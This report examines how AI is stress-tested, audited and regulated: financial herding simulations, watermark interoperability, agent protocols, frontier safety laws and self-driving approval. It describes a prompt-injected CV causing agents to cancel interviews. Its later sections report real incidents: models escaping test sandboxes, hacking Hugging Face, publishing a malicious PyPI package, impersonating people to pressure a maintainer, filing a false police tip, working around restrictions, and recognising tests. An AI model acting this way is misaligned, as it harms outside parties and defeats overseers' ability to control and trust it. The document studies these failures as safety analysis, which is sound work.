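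A test of AI's effect on markets is further off. In a system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England examines how banks, funds and insurers would affect one another in a crisis. Participants respond in rounds as they learn what others have done, and nobody passes or fails. The current exercise, which will end in 2027, covers private markets, where investors lend to and buy companies away from public exchanges. AI is one option for the next exercise, but the Bank had made no decision by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

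The first results from testing British firms against a frontier AI scenario will therefore come in 2027 at the earliest. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), issued in November, covers the same risks. It contains special features on AI adoption and on AI's connection with cyber risk, and a warning about heavy reliance on a few suppliers.

### Simulating a herd of trading agents

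The herding simulations became a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, researchers are building an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, and study how both kinds interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints.

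In a controlled market, researchers can vary one possible cause of herding while holding others constant. For example, they could give ten agents the same model, then ten different models, and compare how often the agents sell together. The plan for BIS's *Project Logos* also includes looking for amplification under stress and testing ways to change the agents' behaviour. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggested remedies such as including public policy goals in the agents' objectives or using "kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a market.

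In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents might also collude and make it harder for others to buy and sell. The project was still under way later that month, and BIS plans a proof-of-concept report. A proof of concept can show that herding is possible and help identify its causes, but it can't give the probability of a crash, which also depends on how many real funds use such agents, how much money the agents control and who takes the other side of their trades.

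Perhaps few funds use them this way so far. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents that could take actions within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover all uses. The Bank found in July that, in trading, firms mostly used autonomous AI for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks.

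The simulation's results may also depend on how its prompts are worded, as benchmark scores do. Ten agents with identical instructions might herd because of the instructions rather than the shared model. Researchers would need to vary the prompts, models and market rules before drawing conclusions about real funds.

### Can a scenario anticipate the real shock?

Critics of stress testing object that supervisors prepare for the crisis they can imagine. For example, the scenario for the private markets exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a slowdown in AI development. During the exercise, regulators also became worried about the opposite problem, which the scenario doesn't cover: AI that improves so fast that companies can't keep their computer systems secure.

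A stress-test scenario can expose a weakness without predicting the event that triggers it. A bank that can restore payments after losing its main cloud supplier benefits whether the cause is an AI-enabled attack, a faulty update or a fire. Supervisors can also start with a failure, such as three days without card payments, and work backwards to its possible causes. Breeden's speech included proposals that don't depend on one cause, such as enabling one bank to provide another's basic services during disruption, as Ukraine has arranged since 2022.

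This reply works better for operational failures than for herding. A bank can practise restoring its systems without knowing who damaged them. But trading agents' behaviour in a crisis depends on what they are reacting to, so a general recession scenario may not reveal that they all respond the same way to one kind of news.

Stress test results also go out of date. In the Bank's first system-wide exercise, investors withdrew money from funds, the funds sold assets, and banks became more cautious about lending cash with government bonds as security. This showed that such lending could tighten in a severe crisis. The finding still matters, but the firms most at risk have changed. Hedge funds were net lenders in this market at the time of the exercise, but by July 2026 they were net borrowers and so more exposed if lenders pull back.

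### Can firms game a published test?

If banks know the scenario in advance, they can prepare for the test without reducing their risk. The invented bank's consumer loans lose 12% of their value in the scenario. Suppose it moves £10 billion from these loans into an asset that is just as risky but loses only 2% in the supervisor's model. Its projected loss falls by £1 billion and its capital ratio rises from 10% to about 10.9%, although the bank is no safer. If every bank does the same, they will all hold the asset that the supervisor understands least.

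If a red team publishes a thousand attacks, an AI developer can train its system to resist those thousand. The system's score will rise even if a slightly different attack still works.

Secrecy prevents some of this, but outsiders who can't see the scenario, the loss estimates or the attacks can't tell whether the test was severe, and a supervisor under pressure could quietly make it easier. Banks also find it harder to correct a mistaken model they can't examine.

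A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and pass mark in advance, change the scenario each time, and release the details afterwards. Red teams can publish old attacks while keeping a fresh set for the next test. Publishing the details of cyber tests can be dangerous even afterwards, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. Supervisors may have to keep firm-level results confidential and publish only the common problems. The public can then learn that some banks took too long to restore payments, but customers won't know whether theirs was one of them.

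## What does interoperability testing establish?

Some failures that stress tests look for begin where one system sends information to another. An interoperability test examines that connection directly, and a pass is evidence only about the products, versions and functions tested. For AI, these tests matter most for agents that pass work to another company's software and for the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Those marks help few people if only the company that added them can read them.

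### Why two conforming products can fail together

*Conformance Testing*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines conformance testing as determining how far a single implementation of a standard meets that standard's individual requirements. The tester acts as the other side of the exchange and controls every message, which makes it possible to send invalid ones and see how the implementation reacts.

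Both sides in an interoperability test are real products, so testers can use only the functions those products offer. According to ETSI's *Interoperability Testing*, they cannot deliberately cause protocol errors, which are breaches of the rules for exchanging messages. Two hospital systems could therefore pass the test even if one of them would crash on receiving a damaged file.

Conformance tests have the opposite weakness, because two products can both pass and still be unable to work together. Suppose a standard for recruitment software requires each product to support at least one of two formats for exchanging CVs, PDF or structured text. The ranking software sends only structured text, and the hospital's personnel system reads only PDFs. Both conform to the standard, but they cannot exchange CVs.

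According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, conformance testing alone gives reasonable assurance of interoperability if a specification has no optional features. Many protocols have optional features. ETSI's *Achieving Interoperable Standards* lists other causes of interoperability failure, including ambiguous requirements, loosely defined interfaces and the use of a standard beyond its original purpose.

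### The cost of testing every pair

Testing every pair of *n* products takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tests, because each product has *n* − 1 possible partners and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten products need 45 tests and a hundred need 4,950. If customers use two versions of each of the ten products, the 45 pairs become 180 combinations. Updating one product makes some of the results out of date.

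Testing against a reference implementation, a product that developers treat as a model of how to follow the standard, reduces the work because ten products need only ten tests. This shortcut assumes that products which work with the reference also work with each other. If the reference can accept and send CVs in both formats, the ranking software and the personnel system will each pass but will still fail to work with each other.

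Developers can also bring their products to a joint test event and try many combinations in a few days. ETSI's events, called Plugtests, typically last five days and accept anything from early prototypes to finished products, according to ETSI's *Testing and interoperability*. ETSI also uses them to find inconsistencies in the standards. If two competent teams read the same clause differently, the clause probably needs rewriting.

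### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that people can detect that AI generated or altered the content. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

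#### How one company reads another's mark

Content Credentials are the most widely shared kind of mark. They are signed information attached to a file (metadata) and follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator writes a record, called a manifest, that AI made the image. It ties the record to the image with a code calculated from the image's data, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the key's owner. Anyone's software can then recalculate the code, check the signature, and look for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's public trust list.

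The signature exposes tampering, but it doesn't help if someone removes the whole manifest, which can be done by taking a screenshot. Many companies therefore add a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice. Watermarks survive more kinds of editing than a manifest but carry less information, and a detector for one watermarking technique generally cannot read another.

Sharing a technique doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI has adopted Google's watermark, SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. Yet a European Broadcasting Union survey of detectors (EBU, 2026) found that Google's detector works only on content made with Google's AI, and OpenAI's only on content from OpenAI. Meta uses its own watermark.

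Software can read another company's mark correctly and still give a misleading result. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the manual for its checking service, the service can name the issuer of another company's manifest and report that the manifest is valid, yet still return "not_detected" as the main result, because that field covers only OpenAI's own credentials. A newspaper whose software reads only that field would miss a valid mark.

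#### What the EU code asks for

In June 2026 the European Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). By 18 November its section for providers had 103 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The code concludes that in most cases no single technique meets all four legal requirements, so signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs neither.

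Signatories must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. Their marks should withstand ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks on the marks. The code sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks.

For metadata, signatories have to adopt established standards from the start. Watermarks have no such standards, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable in at least one of these ways:

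- a common method for sending a query to the right company's detector and interpreting the reply;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use;
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that others can join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

This standard also has options, so one company could rely on signposts while another joins a shared detector that doesn't look for them. The standard addresses part of this problem by requiring that a shared detector be able to work with other detection solutions. But nobody will know how well the combinations work until someone tests them, and the 103 signatories form 5,253 pairs.

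The Commission calls the code a "legally certain pathway" to demonstrating compliance, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A market surveillance authority can still review a company's tests and find them inadequate.

#### What the C2PA programme tests

C2PA's conformance programme covers generators, which create Content Credentials; validators, which read them; and the authorities that issue certificates. A generator must produce manifests that follow the specification and sign them with a certificate from the trust list, while a validator must return the correct result for a manifest. Applicants supply documents and diagrams and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Each conforming product has one of two assurance levels, based on its security,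 such as how it stores its signing keys.

C2PA's conformance programme examines products one at a time, so C2PA goes too far when it says that its list of conforming products "guarantees interoperability across products". However, C2PA also publishes test files, some deliberately faulty and others made by conforming generators. A developer can run a validator on these files to check whether it reads the output of other companies' products. This comes close to an interoperability test without requiring the companies to meet.

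Neither the programme nor the test files can show what happens to a manifest after someone posts the image. A social network may delete the manifest on upload, or read it but display none of its information.

#### Do the marks survive?

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a reporter uploaded one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms in October 2025. All eight removed its Content Credentials. Only YouTube told users that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. One video is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but the result suggests that removing the credentials was normal practice at the time.

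Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run larger tests of whether platforms label AI content. These tests don't directly measure whether marks survive, because a platform can read a mark without labelling the content. In its first audit, also in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

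These averages combine very different results for different pairs of companies. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a summary by a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Their failures must therefore have involved content from the other two companies in the audit, Google and Meta. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site, which would leave platforms no credentials to read.

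A detector can miss even images from its own company's generator. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's new detector on 40 images made with Meta's generator. It recognised all 40 originals, but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Even the result on the originals is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test runs.

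California began requiring large providers to offer public detectors on the same day in August that Article 50(2) took effect. That month, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no detector for seven of the 13 providers it checked. Only one of the other providers had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

The law requires the provider of the generator to mark content. The code only encourages signatories that run social networks to preserve metadata, so a provider can do everything the code requires and the mark can still be lost the first time someone uploads the image. The absence of a mark therefore does not show that a person made the image.

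### Agents that use tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI agents use other software. A program gives the agent a list of tools, describing each one and the form of input it takes. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents give tasks to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to contact it.

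In the hospital, a recruitment agent could use MCP to request the top twenty applicants from the ranking software, then use A2A to have another supplier's scheduling agent arrange the interviews. Without common protocols, someone would have to write a separate connector for each combination.

Both protocols contain options. In MCP as it stood in 2025, the two sides began by declaring which version and optional features they supported. Version 0.3 of A2A defined three ways to carry messages and required an agent to support at least one. Two agents can therefore both conform but be unable to exchange messages, because one supports only the first way and the other only the second, like the two products that used different CV formats. The first agent can at least find this out from the card before it sends anything.

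A2A publishes a test suite called a Technology Compatibility Kit, and MCP publishes conformance tests for the programs on either side of a connection. These tests check one implementation at a time against the specification, so a developer whose product passes still has to test it with the products it is likely to connect to.

NIST's work in this area is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The same month it proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what each one may do. Identity matters because a correctly formatted request doesn't show that the sender had any right to make it.

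#### Correct messages, wrong actions

Suppose a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to cancel everyone else's interviews. The ranking software copies the instruction into its summary, and the recruitment agent passes the summary to the scheduling agent, which cancels the interviews. Every message has the right format and arrives intact, so all three products would pass an interoperability test. The scheduling agent might also have behaved safely in its developer's own tests, where only staff could give it instructions.

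Misunderstandings can accumulate even without an attacker. If a request passes through five hand-offs, and each independently preserves the request's meaning 99% of the time, about 5% of requests will go wrong. Testers who examine each connection separately may consider all five acceptable. To find the combined failure rate, they would have to follow tasks from start to finish and check what the agents did, such as which nurses received an invitation.

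### Is easier connection worth the risk?

The economic argument for interoperability is that it gives buyers a choice of supplier. If the hospital's personnel system works with only one company's ranking software, that company can raise its prices or neglect faults, because the hospital would find it expensive to leave. With a common interface, the hospital can switch, and a new supplier can compete without first building a connector for every personnel system on the market.

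Common formats also make oversight easier. A fact-checker with a suspicious image may now have to try several companies' detectors, and a hospital that uses agents from five suppliers may need five tools to monitor them. If all the agents recorded their actions in the same format, one tool could follow a task from agent to agent and show where it went wrong.

But a common interface also lets faults spread between products. The hidden instruction could reach the scheduling agent only because the three products were easy to connect. If many suppliers use the same free software to implement a protocol, a flaw in that software can affect all of them at once. Agents that connect easily may also react together, as in the earlier example of trading agents.

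This is a better argument for restricting what connected agents may do than for keeping them incompatible. Companies that want their products to work together will connect them anyway, through private connectors that fewer people examine. The hospital can adopt the common protocol but let the scheduling agent only propose changes, so that a recruiter has to approve any cancellation. An interoperability test could check that restriction by sending a properly formatted request to cancel every interview and confirming that the agent refuses.

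## How are general-purpose models assessed when they have no single intended use?

A general-purpose model can draft a hospital discharge letter and help a programmer find a security flaw. Its developer can't validate it for one intended use, because customers choose the uses, often long after release. Conformity assessment is also difficult, because assessors need settled requirements and nobody has agreed how much help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is too much, or how to measure it. Lawmakers have instead told developers to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks, and to write a safety framework and follow it.

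These checks don't replace the ones for particular uses, since evidence that a model is bad at planning cyberattacks doesn't show how it ranks nurses. If the ranking company builds its software on a general-purpose model, it still has to assess the finished software as a high-risk system.

### From a capability test to a decision

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The developer names a risk, describes the capability level at which that risk would become unacceptable without more protection, and commits to particular safeguards. It then tests each model against that threshold.

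Suppose a developer is worried about attacks on company networks. It sets the threshold at breaking into a simulated network, without human help, in at least half of attempts. A new model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, so under the framework the developer must add filters that block requests to carry out such attacks, guard the model more closely against theft, and get a named executive to approve the release. With only 20 attempts, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a model slightly below the threshold could easily have got the same result.

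As in red teaming, failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one, so testers try to bring out a model's best performance by giving it better instructions, better tools or more time. They call this elicitation, and may switch off the model's filters to do it. They need separate tests of whether the filters work and whether the model ever attacks a network without being asked.

### What the laws require

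| | EU: Article 55 and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure to the state from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Subject | Systemic risks and safeguards | Catastrophic risks and safeguards | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus the developer's compliance |
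| Who checks | The provider, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the AI Office can also evaluate models | The developer | The developer | The developer and, from 2028, an independent auditor every year |
| Yardstick | The Act's general duties and the provider's framework | The developer's framework | The developer's framework | The law and the developer's framework |
| Published | Summaries, where necessary, under the code | Framework and a report on each new model | Much as in California | Framework, model reports and information on audit results |

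#### The EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

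A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide what level of risk is acceptable, give their reasons, and send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified.

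The code also requires providers to identify who is responsible for each part of risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the invented developer, the board might oversee cyber risk, one executive might own it, a safety team might monitor it, and internal auditors might check the team's work. If someone later uses the model in an attack, investigators can find out who accepted the risk and on what evidence.

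By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission presents the code as comparable to such a standard, but only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. A provider could therefore follow the whole code and still have to convince the AI Office that its evaluations were good enough.

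#### The American states

The Illinois law is based on California's SB 53, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both apply to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks. In California, these are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

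New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Latham & Watkins finds no such requirement in California's or New York's law. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

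The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models operate in all three states. The audit requirement may spread in the same way, because a developer that hires an auditor for Illinois can show the results to customers anywhere.

#### Checking a company against its own promises

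In all three states, the developer sets most of the criteria it is audited against. If the hypothetical developer had set its threshold at 90% of attempts instead of half, its model would not have reached the threshold, and an auditor could correctly report that the company had followed its framework. The audit is closer to verification than to validation, because it can confirm that the company followed its plan without showing that the plan was adequate.

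Legislators had reasons for leaving thresholds to developers. A limit written into law in 2025 might already be useless because its tests would be too easy for current models. Publishing the frameworks also puts some pressure on a developer with weak thresholds, since researchers and customers can compare its framework with those of its competitors. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it risks breaking the law. But public comparison works only if the thresholds are specific. An auditor can check little if a developer promises only to act when a model provides "significant" help to attackers.

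The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a large provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same limit as for high-risk systems.

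### Government testers

Two governments also have their own specialists who test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for risks before models reach the public. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, developers trust the institute enough to let it switch off their misuse filters, so that it can measure what a model can do without them. A member of the public testing the released product may learn only how well the filters work.

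The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department reorganised the US AI Safety Institute under this new name and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also tests foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents based on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

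The UK and US governments didn't create AISI and CAISI to license models or issue certificates. The institutes' test results can inform a developer's decision to release a model or a minister's view of the risks, but testing by either institute doesn't mean that a model has passed a conformity assessment.

### How much confidence can an audit give?

A clean report from an auditor, like one from a red team, means little to readers who don't know how much time and access the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. The level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could report a high level of confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

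| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, with some internal documents | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
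| 2: moderate | Several months or more; partial access to the model's internals, logs, records and staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed models; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
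| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The main change comes between the second and third levels. At the first two, an auditor can find mistakes and careless work but has to assume that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. At the third, the auditor should detect most concealment. The fourth is meant to satisfy a reader who expects cheating, such as a government checking that a rival country is complying with an AI agreement.

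Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model that customers never see can still cause harm if staff use it internally or someone steals it, and a test of the released product would miss both risks. They want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding about a model's filters may no longer hold if the company has since replaced them.

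The levels would make the Illinois audits easier to interpret. "Annual" and "independent" describe how often an audit happens and who does it, but a reader also needs to know whether the auditor reran any of the tests or only read the company's account of them. But a higher level wouldn't make a weak framework stronger. The example conclusion for level 2 is that a company followed its own release procedure, and an auditor could be certain of that even if the procedure lets dangerous models through.

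### When tests affect real people

An agent may behave differently on the real internet than in a closed simulation, so testers have given agents real internet access. These tests repeatedly went wrong in the summer of 2026.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth, which it had found in August among runs that the first review had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises whose instructions said there was no internet access, but an error had left the connection open.

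In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software, and fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic built a similar exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both figures come from tests of the same model family, and neither estimates how often customers would see such behaviour. They differ so much because few of the reviewed runs combined an open connection with a task likely to lead the model to use it.

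#### The British incident

AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Nine of those incidents occurred in the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one in the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

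One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer, who did not know this was part of a test, refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

These results don't show that Mythos 5 has a 21% failure rate. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without breaking the rules. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since other agents broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

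#### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions on paid data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than those from the summer.

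In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. Anthropic's specification for safe behaviour had left out a need, as a product maker's specification can.

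The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. But Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent it on 18 July and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Most of the October cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

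*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic had already introduced a program that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It is also adding live monitoring and checking that each exercise has a legitimate solution.

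### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model in isolation protects people outside the test, but it can make the test easier for the model to recognise. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how carefully it behaves in use.

Suppose testers run 300 trials and see no harmful action. By the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Now suppose the model classified 80% of the trials as tests and acted more cautiously in all of those, though the testers may not know which ones they were. Only the other 60 trials are evidence of how the model behaves when it does not detect a test, and they support an upper limit of only about 5%.

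OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document describing the model's safety tests, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Such measurements are hard to interpret because they depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, and models don't write down everything that influences them. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or call something a test when it isn't one.

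Mythos 5 did the latter. During the PyPI incident, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but had changed its mind by September. When its researchers restarted the model partway through the incident with stronger clues that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when shown the same clues without the rest of the task. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

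A model that classifies its situation as a test may behave carefully if it also infers that it is being observed, or recklessly if it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Test results can therefore look better or worse than they otherwise would. Testers may not know which, so they can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed margin.

This also makes improvements hard to confirm. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But in every such case, the newer models first wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results don't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about concluding that they would.

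Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. None had given the model a task with no legitimate solution in a setting with mixed signs of simulation and reality. Anthropic has since added such a test, but considers designing evaluations that represent how a model will behave in use to be an open research problem. Testers of a general-purpose model have no single intended use to start from, so they have to guess which of countless situations will matter. They also have to make the test realistic enough for the model to treat as real, without letting it reach anyone who hasn't agreed to take part.

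## How are the instruments combined to approve automated vehicles?

A regulator has to decide whether a car can drive itself safely before the car has driven far enough to prove that it can. No single instrument is enough to decide this, so new United Nations rules combine an audit of the manufacturer, a structured safety argument, simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale. This combination of checks suits driving better than most uses of AI, because crashes leave evidence and the car can be compared with human drivers.

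### Why test miles are not enough

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. The calculation is the one for clean test runs, with each mile as a test:

(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives *n* ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

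Even these figures assume an almost perfect record. Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. A test can show that they are safer only if it runs long enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If human drivers would have caused *N* deaths over the same distance, the count would vary by roughly √*N* by chance, so 0.2*N* has to exceed about 1.645√*N*. *N* must therefore be about 68, which takes 6.2 billion miles, and even then the test would succeed only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, since the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years.

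Fleets are much larger now. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. But those miles would be split among several companies, whose software keeps changing. The cars would also drive them only after entering service, so the data would not be available to a regulator deciding whether to allow a new model.

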